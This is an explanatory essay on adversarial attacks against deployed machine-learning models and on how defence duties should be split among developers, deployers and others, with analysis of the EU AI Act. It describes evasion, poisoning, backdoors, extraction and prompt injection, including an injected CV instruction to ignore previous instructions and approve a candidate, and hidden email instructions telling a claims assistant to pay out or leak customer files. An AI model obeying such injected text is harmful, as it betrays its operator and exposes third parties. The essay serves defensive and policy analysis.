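# Who must defend deployed machine-learning models against attack, and what evidence of defence a standard should demand

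## What is an attack on a deployed model, and who is involved?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. During training, a procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the examples. The finished model then produces outputs for new inputs. Some models classify their inputs, for example by labelling an X-ray as normal or an email as spam. Language models produce text, and a growing number of them work as agents, meaning that other software carries out the actions specified in the text, such as opening a file or making a payment.

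An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model err, misbehave or reveal information by exploiting how it learns or computes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the earliest work to 1988. By 2004 researchers had shown that the simple models then common in spam filters were vulnerable to attack, and from 2013 they showed the same for neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

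### The main kinds of attack

In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model's output is wrong, but doesn't change the model itself, so the attack happens after deployment. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue for engineers and lawyers, gives the example of an X-ray to which researchers added noise, changing the model's prediction from normal to abnormal. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. According to US prosecutors, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of the identity service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

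Poisoning happens during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or a ready-made component that the developer builds on, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious mail would get through. Training does not always end at release, and this filter kept updating on new mail. A small share of bad data can do a lot of damage. In one experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by about 75% for half of the patients.

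A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves a model working normally unless the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Researchers built a classifier for US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs only when a particular sticker was on them. A buyer who tests such a model on ordinary signs will find nothing wrong, and some backdoors survive further training on the buyer's own data. CEN/CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft from two of Europe's official standards bodies, extends the term "data poisoning" to cover tampering with the documents that a model looks up while it is running.

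A confidentiality attack extracts training data, weights or hidden instructions that the model's owner meant to keep secret. Attackers usually do this after deployment, by querying the model. Researchers used 1,150 queries over ten minutes to reproduce a commercial service's model that classified people as good or bad credit risks. Other confidentiality attacks reveal information about people in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an outsider who establishes that someone's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a working copy of a model can prepare an evasion attack in private.

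Prompt injection is an attack on a language model in use. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, to turn it against the purpose of its user or operator. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the system. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions in as an ordinary user. The distinction affects who is harmed, since the victim of indirect injection is often the legitimate user.

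Such attacks now occur outside research settings. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. The injected text does not always come from a criminal. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the large cloud company sent visiting AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts as part of its measures against abuse and said that it would stop.

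### Why a small change is enough

Simple arithmetic shows how an alteration too slight to notice can change a model's answer. Suppose a model takes 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness values of a small image on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, which is 0.01 for some inputs and −0.01 for the others, and adds up the results. The model accepts the image if the total is above zero and rejects it if the total is below zero.

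Suppose an image scores +0.15. An attacker lowers the score by moving every brightness value by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. In a picture with 256 levels of brightness, that is about five levels. Each change takes only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 off the score, but 1,000 of them together take off 0.2. The score falls to −0.05, and the model rejects the image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form. If an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by up to ε × m × n. The more inputs there are, the less each one has to change to produce the same shift. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by 0.0002 would be enough.

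Random noise of the same size does far less, because its pushes mostly cancel. Adding or subtracting 0.02 at random in the example would typically shift the score by about 0.006, some thirty times less than the attack. A developer who tests a model on noisy images has therefore learned very little about how it fares against an opponent. Training on noise helps hardly more. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a neural network that read handwritten digits, and it got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks that they had first trained on random noise still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. (The changes in this test were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, though people could still read the digits without difficulty.)

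The arithmetic is exact for a linear score, but a neural network is not a simple sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave enough like one for the same reasoning to apply, and the success of their attack is evidence for this but not proof. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists rival explanations. One is that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of the space of possible inputs, which ordinary data almost never reach. Another is that models rely on features of the data that do predict the right answer but that a slight change can destroy.

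### How this differs from an ordinary software flaw

Most security flaws in ordinary software are mistakes that a programmer can correct once someone finds them. SQL injection is the usual comparison. A website puts a visitor's text into a database command, and if the programmer was careless, the database will run a command that the visitor typed. The fix is to send the database the command and the text separately, so that it can never treat the text as a command.

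Vassilev and colleagues liken prompt injection to SQL injection, while David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. A language model receives its developer's instructions and an outsider's text as one sequence, and it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the whole. It has no separate channel for instructions that a patch could enforce. David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, as SQL injection does. The two views are compatible, since the first is about the cause of the flaw and the second is about the remedy, which matters more to anyone who has to defend a system.

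With evasion, too, there is often no faulty line of code to patch. In the sum above, the code is correct, and the attacker exploits the same weights that make the model useful. To change those weights, the developer has to retrain the model. The best-known way to make a model more resistant, adversarial training, adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues report that this usually makes a model less accurate on clean inputs, though Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error on clean digits fall from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial training also cut their network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but almost one attack in five still succeeded, even though the network had trained against the same attack method. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, accordingly requires developers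 to supply security patches only "where possible".

Many firms build their products on the same few language models, so a weakness in one model can affect all of its customers at once. A flaw in a popular software library can spread in the same way, but a single patch usually fixes it. Changing supplier may not help either, because Goodfellow and colleagues noted that different models, trained on different data, often misclassify the same altered input. An attacker can therefore practise on one model to attack another.

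Many of these attackers break no access rule. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed eleven kinds of deliberate attack and judged that seven of them, including evasion and poisoning, involve no violation of access in the traditional technical sense. The attacker sends a query or a piece of data, such as an image or an email, as any user is allowed to, so passwords and permissions do little to prevent the attack.

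AI systems can also have ordinary software flaws, and an attacker can sometimes get at a model through a bug in a program it depends on. Developers can fix such a bug by patching the code, and CEN/CENELEC leave it to conventional cybersecurity standards.

### The parties, and an invented insurer

An insurer might buy access to a language model and build a claims assistant on it. The assistant reads customers' emails and can open customer files and approve payments of up to 500 euros. Larger payments go to a member of staff. A customer writes that hail broke a skylight and attaches a roofer's bill for 320 euros. The assistant checks the policy and approves the payment.

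An attacker could send the insurer an email with hidden instructions to approve a payment that nobody is owed or to copy another customer's file into the reply. David C advises assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can use. For the insurer, that means access to the payment function and the customer files. The 500-euro limit does not protect the files, and it caps each payment but not the number of payments, so forty successful emails could cost 20,000 euros.

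| Party | Role | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds or adapts a model or AI system | The language-model company, and also the insurer, which built the assistant |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority | The insurer |
| Data supplier | Provides or controls data that the model learns from or looks up | Websites whose text went into training; the insurer, for its customer files |
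| User | Works with the system or writes to it | Claims staff and customers |
| Affected third party | Bears consequences without using the system | A policyholder who never wrote in, but whose file ends up in a stranger's inbox |
| Attacker | Tries to make the system err, misbehave or reveal something | Anyone with an email address, a dishonest customer included |

One firm can hold several of these roles, as ETSI acknowledges in its own, slightly different list. The EU AI Act adds the term "provider" for whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The insurer looks like both the provider and the deployer of its assistant under that definition, even though it did not train the language model inside. It cannot change that model's weights unless the supplier allows it, and the supplier may not know that the model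 has been connected to a payment system.

### Law, standard, guidance and conformity assessment

The rules that apply to these parties differ in force. A law binds everyone within its scope. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, for instance, sets cybersecurity requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A standard is a technical document agreed by the committees of a standards body, and firms follow it by choice unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard if the European Commission has asked for it and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law in question. CEN/CENELEC wrote their draft at the Commission's request to support Article 15(5), but in May 2026 it was still out for comment and so gave no such presumption.

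Guidance is advice; NIST, for example, notes that its taxonomy sets no legal standard and provides no defence under any law. In a conformity assessment, the maker of a product or an outside body checks the product against the requirements of a law or standard. ETSI publishes its requirements and the method for assessing them in separate documents. A system that passes can still be attacked successfully, and CEN/CENELEC state as a principle in their draft that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks.

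## Who ought to bear the work of defence?

Since no known defence stops every attack, somebody has to decide how much protection is worth having, build it, and maintain it after release. Developers, deployers, data suppliers and users could each do some of this work. Who should do it is a separate question from who should compensate the victim when a defence fails. People often confuse the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out, and focusing only on liability hides much of what responsibility involves. For example, an insurer that uses a model can have a duty to its customers to set it up carefully, even if no court would hold the insurer liable for failing to do so.

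### Why the attacker's guilt does not settle it

In the insurer's case, the person who hides instructions in an email is committing fraud and is the only one who meant any harm, but the insurer can also be to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in tying blame to two conditions, causing a harm and being at fault in doing so. Several people can meet both conditions for the same harm. An insurer that lets an email-reading assistant open every customer file, knowing that anyone can email the assistant, has been careless, and the fraudster's worse conduct does not lessen the insurer's fault.

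There is also a practical reason, which is that threats of punishment or lawsuits deter only people whom the law can reach. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in a survey of the economics of liability, list reasons why wrongdoers often pay for only a fraction of the harm they do: they stay anonymous, they have too little money, or the damage is spread so thinly that no victim bothers to sue. All of these apply to a stranger sending emails from another country. Most defensive work also has to be done before an attack, when there is no attacker to blame yet.

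### Many hands

Even leaving the attacker aside, many people may share responsibility for a failure. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands" in computing, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who should answer when it fails. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, recount four levels at which the problem arises. No single person in a company makes every decision about a product. Different teams build different parts, often using other people's software. The finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault.

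Machine learning lengthens the chain of contributors to a product. One group defines the task and gathers data, another trains many versions of the model and picks the best, and a third watches it after release. If the model is built from a ready-made one, that one has its own long list of contributors. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical drone maker that takes a vision model posted online by academics, converts it to a different software framework and runs it on a commercial cloud. An attack on the image recognition then makes the drone fail and hurt someone. The paper found no settled answer to who would be liable.

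The chain also makes excuses easier. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate both in tests and in use, its makers can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. Cooper and colleagues reply that the margin of error results from human decisions, since somebody chose to release a system with that margin. The same reply applies to a firm that accepts a 5% attack success rate and then treats each successful attack as bad luck.

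Cooper and colleagues suggest naming many or all of the contributors as accountable, with standards of care and audits at each stage. They do not conclude that having many contributors makes blame impossible to trace. Their proposal still leaves open which contributors should do which work.

### Creation, control and profit

The party that created the weakness seems an obvious candidate, and for most weaknesses in a model this is the developer, since the insurer did not train or alter the weights. Yet a model that can follow text can also be misled by it, so the developer may have made no mistake that it could simply have avoided. The insurer also contributed to the danger by connecting the model to a payment system, because a language model that reads a malicious email can do little harm without such a connection. Their parts in creating the danger support a duty for both firms to deal with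 it, but do not determine how much each should do.

Control over the setting is a clearer reason to assign the work of defence to the deployer. The insurer decides which files the assistant can open and when a member of staff must approve a payment. *Agentic AI and Security (2025)*, a guide for people who build software with AI agents, advises running language models in controlled containers and in small steps that people can review because, it says, no existing agent system is secure against prompt injection. Only whoever runs the system can follow this advice. Control also limits every other ground for assigning the work, since nobody can be obliged to take a measure they cannot carry out.

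Profit is a better guide to who should fund a defence than to who should build it. It seems unfair for a firm to keep the gains from a risky product and leave the risk to others. Cooper and colleagues describe a software industry that has done much of this, claiming strong property rights while disclaiming liability in its terms of service. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that tort law does not generally require developers to compensate others for economic losses caused by bad code. But profit does not single out one responsible party, because the developer and the insurer both profit, and policyholders may gain a little through lower premiums. The size of a firm's profit also has no bearing on whether it can fix anything.

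### The cheapest defender

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a more exact test in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He treats the main function of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The burden should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident for the least money. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree in advance that whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply should do so. In reality such bargaining is too expensive, so the courts should put the burden where the bargain would have put it.

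Suppose that 200 insurers have built claims assistants on the same language model. The developer can harden the model for 1.5 million euros by training it further to ignore instructions in customers' emails, or each insurer can install its own filter for incoming emails for 20,000 euros, a total of 4 million. If both measures stop the same share of attacks, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider, because hardening costs 2.5 million euros less. If fewer than 75 insurers shared the model, the filters would be cheaper.

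The insurers could share the cost of the hardening, but each would do better by letting the other 199 pay. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of bargaining. They also propose that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on the party who can most easily induce that avoider to act. Here that is probably the developer, which already has a contract with every insurer and can add 7,500 euros to the price.

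Another defence, narrowing the assistant's permissions, must fall to the insurers because the developer does not run their systems. Each insurer can limit its assistant to opening only the file of the customer who wrote and to paying out no more than a set total per day. This costs 2,000 euros per insurer, or 400,000 in all.

To see whether both measures are worth having, suppose that without defence the attacks would cost each insurer 40,000 euros over the same period, or 8 million in all, including the harm to policyholders. Hardening or filters would halve the number of successful attacks, and narrower permissions would halve the damage from each.

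| Measures taken | Cost of measures (million euros) | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Filters only | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Hardening only | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Narrower permissions only | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Filters and narrower permissions | 4.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Hardening and narrower permissions | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The cheapest combination needs work from both the developer and the insurers. This fits Schäfer and Schönenberger's distinction between accidents that either party could prevent alone, which suit Calabresi's rule, and accidents where both parties need to take care. The choice between hardening and filters is of the first kind. In the second kind, each party should add precautions until the next euro spent would save only a euro of losses, given what the other party is doing.

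All these figures are invented, and changing them could change the result. Once the insurers have narrowed their permissions, hardening saves a quarter of the original losses, so it pays for itself only if those losses exceed 6 million euros. A regulator would seldom know the losses precisely enough to tell. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, calls the search for the cheapest cost avoider a useful way to begin, but complains that Calabresi condemned the existing law of negligence without studying how it worked in practice. The test can also assign the work to someone other than the developer. *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) applies it to people who break securities law using AI tools, and concludes that the tools' providers are unlikely to be the cheapest avoiders.

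### People who never chose the risk

The policyholder whose file ends up in a stranger's inbox chose neither the model nor its permissions, and may not know that the assistant exists. Suppose that people like her bear 38,000 of the 40,000 euros of losses per insurer. Narrowing the permissions would still cost 2,000 euros and save 20,000, but the insurer would receive only 1,000 euros of that saving. An insurer that considered only its own costs and savings would therefore leave the permissions wide.

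The duty to defend a model is owed to those exposed to the risk, though exposure does not make them good defenders against it. The developer and the insurer may divide the work between them by contract, but they are not entitled to agree that nobody will do it, because the policyholder is not a party to the contract.

Under Calabresi's rule, as Schäfer and Schönenberger state it, the burden goes to whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, even if that is the victim. If policyholders could protect themselves for a few euros each by never emailing a medical record, the rule might put the burden on them. But besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed gave two further grounds for deciding whose interests the law should protect, the distribution of wealth and "other justice reasons". A person who gains almost nothing from a system and had no say in it has a strong claim to protection on either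 of these further grounds.

### Dividing the work within a firm

Dividing the duty of defence by measure requires a list of measures. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) drew one up in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* by asking where an attacker could interfere with a deployed model and which profession has the skills to respond. The first three columns below follow their table, and the last applies it to the insurer.

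| Point of attack | Defence | Professional role | Firm, in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Cleaning inputs before the model receives them | System and software developers | Either |
| Sensors and input devices | Testing for reliability | Operations engineers | Insurer |
| Communication channel | Network defence, cryptography | Network and IT security staff | Both, at their own ends |
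| Operating system | Intrusion detection, access control | Network and IT security staff | Each for its own servers |
| Structure of the model | Formal methods | Data scientists | Developer |
| Adaptive attack | Models that keep learning and changing | Data scientists, network staff | Mostly the developer |

Gupta and Dasgupta were right that no single profession covers the whole list. A data scientist may be good at retraining a model but know little about securing a server. They also found that most defences other than cleaning the inputs are unsuitable once a model is in use, often because they require retraining. An insurer that has only bought access to a model can therefore use few of the defences that act on the model itself.

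Their table covers only roles within a firm, however. They assign work to "data scientists" without specifying whether the developer or the deployer must employ them, and in the row for altered inputs, each firm could reasonably expect the other to act. They also don't consider what anyone owes to people outside these firms, such as the policyholder. They left out poisoning on the grounds that it is not an attack on a deployed system, but the Gmail spam filter case shows that it can be.

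Gupta and Dasgupta also judged that adversarial attacks did not yet call for much beyond ordinary cybersecurity. They argued that lighting, distance and other conditions tend to cancel subtle changes to a physical object, and that an attacker who already controls the network or the server can usually change the output directly. Both points are sensible for cameras and image classifiers, but an instruction injected in an email reaches the model intact, and its author doesn't need to control the network or the server.

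### Objections to a divided duty

The most serious worry about sharing the duty of defence is that each party will leave it to another. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes AI vendors who treated prompt injection, like user error and browser flaws, as "out of scope" for their security programmes. If deployers assume that these vendors are dealing with prompt injection, nobody defends against it. The remedy is to assign each measure to a named party and to make one party responsible by default for measures that nobody thought of. Calabresi and Melamed's rule for uncertain cases supports making the developer that default party, at least where the developer has a contract with every deployer.

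Giving the whole duty to one party can go wrong, although it would be simpler. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that brings a product to some level of safety and a specialist firm that then raises it. The two share revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Suppose, in a simple version, that each unit of safety brings in 4, split equally, and that each firm's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. Each firm then does best by adding one unit, so the product ends up with two units of safety.

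Now suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to ensure that safety reaches at least 1.6. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist must make up the whole 1.6, and the developer earns 3.2 at no cost. If the developer contributes its usual unit, it earns 4 but spends 1, leaving 3. The developer therefore stops contributing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. If the regulator instead requires one unit from the developer and a final safety level of 2.2, safety rises and joint profit increases from 6 to 6.36.

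Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules on specialists alone backfire in a wide range of settings. Their model concerns safety in general and makes strong assumptions, among them that penalties secure full compliance and that both firms can add to the same stock of safety. The second assumption fits hardening and filters fairly well, but not permissions, which only the insurer can narrow.

Another objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Their developers cannot see who is using a model or for what, and cannot update the copies, so it would make no sense to require them to monitor it. They can still harden and test a model before release, publish its known weaknesses and state which uses it is unfit for. The deployer then takes on the monitoring, and a firm that retrains the model becomes a developer itself. This reply is incomplete,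 because a developer that gives its model away cannot recover 7,500 euros from each insurer, and the hardening may not happen unless somebody else funds it.

Small deployers may also lack the skill to defend their models. *Hyperdimensional's How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether small businesses with little or no technical expertise should carry such risks. They probably should not be responsible for filters. Narrowing a model's permissions, however, mostly takes knowledge of the business, such as which payments are routine, and a developer can help by making narrow permissions the default in its tools. A firm that cannot narrow permissions can decline to connect the model to its payment system. The law has long treated people similarly. Posner quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes on the man who is "born hasty and awkward", whose neighbours still require him to meet their standard.

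### When the attacker is in the right

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that defending a model is not always good. A face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops one will also stop the other. They give examples of attacks with good aims. A photographer at a protest might alter pictures before posting them so that software cannot identify the people in them. Someone might test whether a company trained a model on their photograph, to find out whether they can sue. Extracting a lender's model may be one of the few ways to learn whether it takes race or gender into account.

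Some people already use evasion as protest. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning (2021)* describes a group that wears make-up designed to trick face recognition. The group's real purpose is to object to police use of the technology.

Albert and colleagues also fear an arms race. In their scenario, protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered ones. The protesters turn to clothing with patterns that confuse the software, then to specially printed glasses, and the state hardens its models each time. Eventually it stops using faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues concede that this may seem far-fetched, but each step corresponds to published research.

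In the insurer's case, a stronger defence also protects the policyholder. But the people exposed to a government's face-recognition system without having chosen it are the ones trying to evade it, so hardening the system works against them. The reasons for a duty of defence therefore hold only if the system's use is acceptable. For this reason, Albert and colleagues want vendors to examine their customers' human-rights records, refuse some customers, and refuse to harden systems against people such as protesters under an authoritarian government. They admit that similar voluntary measures have struggled to restrain the spyware trade.

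Refusing to sell to a customer is easier to justify than leaving a product weak for everyone. A weakness that helps a dissident also helps people like the man who wore wigs to get past ID.me's face check, and a state with its own engineers can harden a model using public tools. The same defence that stops outsiders from identifying a hospital's patients would also stop people from finding out whether a face-recognition company had used their photographs. A legal right to ask the company would help them without exposing the patients.

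## What does the law require now?

The most explicit legal duty to defend a model against attack is in Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, and it will not apply before December 2027. The duty falls only on providers of high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that an outside body must assess under a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

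### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

The paragraph, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, begins with a general requirement that high-risk systems be "resilient" against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Being resilient is a weaker requirement than being immune, and the article sets no maximum attack success rate. "Unauthorised" is harder to interpret. If it meant "without permission to send an input", the requirement would not cover most evasion and prompt injection, which break no access rule. The same paragraph later names evasion, so the word more plausibly means "without permission to change how the system behaves".

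The next sentence requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The law firm Lewis Silkin observed in 2024 that the Act gives little indication of what "appropriate" might mean for these attacks. CEN/CENELEC are drafting a harmonised standard that is supposed to supply the detail.

The last sentence lists the attacks. Each item has an awkward case at its edge.

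| Wording | What it covers | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| "data poisoning" | Manipulation of the training data | Tampering with documents that a finished model looks up |
| "model poisoning" | Manipulation of pre-trained components used in training | A ready-made model that the buyer never trains further |
| "adversarial examples or model evasion" | Inputs designed to make the model err | Prompt injection, where the model follows an instruction, as it learned to do |
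| "confidentiality attacks" | Extraction of data, weights or hidden instructions | The attacker alters nothing, so the paragraph's opening aim does not fit |
| "model flaws" | Undefined | A flaw is a weakness, not an attack |

Prompt injection is the most important of these cases because the Act does not mention it by name. It probably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake, if a mistake means failing to do what the provider wanted the system to do. Even if it does not count, the general aim at the start of the Act's paragraph would still apply, because a successful injection clearly alters the system's outputs.

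The provider must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. For the claims assistant, prevention might mean hardening the model, and detection might mean an alarm when the assistant approves an unusual run of payments. Staff could respond by switching off the payment function, and the developer could resolve the weakness by retraining the model. "Control for" is the vaguest of the five verbs, but limits on what the assistant can do seem to qualify. The other four verbs suggest that the legislator did not expect prevention to be enough. A provider that offers only a test score for its model has therefore addressed prevention but not the other four.

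"Where appropriate" qualifies the whole list. For example, a developer that trains a small classifier from scratch on its own measurements has little need for measures against poisoned pre-trained components. The phrase doesn't qualify the opening aim, so a provider cannot use it to avoid defending the system at all. But the provider first judges which measures are appropriate, and for most Annex III systems it also carries out its own conformity assessment. Outsiders may not learn which measures it left out until a regulator asks.

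The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning research on robustness deals with unwanted changes in a model's output, whether or not an adversary caused them. The Act covers errors and faults under robustness, in Article 15(4), and attacks under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). A provider could therefore publish a high robustness figure from tests on noisy images alone, without testing the model against attacks.

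### The deployer's duties

Deployers of high-risk systems have separate duties, none specific to attacks. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and ensure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces product rules).

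A deployer's duties therefore depend largely on the provider's instructions. If the claims assistant were high-risk, Article 26 would not clearly require an insurer to narrow the assistant's permissions unless the instructions called for it. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. A provider could add that nobody should connect the system to a payment function without a daily limit, and the law would then require every deployer to comply. If the provider gave no such instruction, deployers would have only their general duties of oversight and monitoring to guide them.

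If financial services law already regulates the internal governance of a deployer, such as a bank or insurer, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the duty to monitor.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a firm that began as a deployer can become responsible for meeting all the requirements of Article 15(5). This happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a software company sells a general email assistant, and an insurer starts using it to price health insurance, a purpose listed in Annex III. The insurer is now the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has never trained a model.

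Such a firm needs help from the company that built the system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, requires the original provider to give the firm technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single line in the terms of sale might be enough, and most vendors would have good reason to include it.

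A company that supplies only the language model inside someone else's high-risk system cannot opt out in this way. It must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the law requires the developer of an open-weight model to make written agreements with firms that downloaded it without telling anyone, which seems unworkable.

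The meaning of "substantial modification" also affects defence, because a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. If retraining a model to resist a new attack counted as one, providers would have a reason to retrain less often. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that in mid-2026 the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on what the term covers and on the division of responsibilities along the supply chain.

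### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider generally has 15 days from the day it becomes aware of the incident, ten if somebody has died, and two for incidents such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and takes over the reporting if it cannot reach the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, gives 24 hours without an answer as an example of when a provider counts as unreachable.

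The Act defines a serious incident by its harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, so an attack does not count as one by itself. A thousand failed prompt injections need no report, and one forged payment of 500 euros probably needs none either. A leak of a customer's medical details might need one, as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Regulators will therefore learn little from these reports about attacks that nearly worked.

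During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that retrains a poisoned model overnight, even if only to protect its customers, could break this rule.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 already applies, but to very few companies. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and give the model and its physical infrastructure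 adequate cybersecurity.

This is only partly a duty to defend models against attack, because the testing is meant to find systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence. A developer could test thoroughly whether people can trick its model into helping with a weapon, but never test whether an email can make it reveal a policyholder's file. The cybersecurity duty is mainly to protect the model itself from theft and sabotage.

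Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice or show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

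The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine these providers on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. In November, the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil-society groups and researchers, who complain that the most demanding obligations rely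 on providers' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

### Which duties apply, and from when

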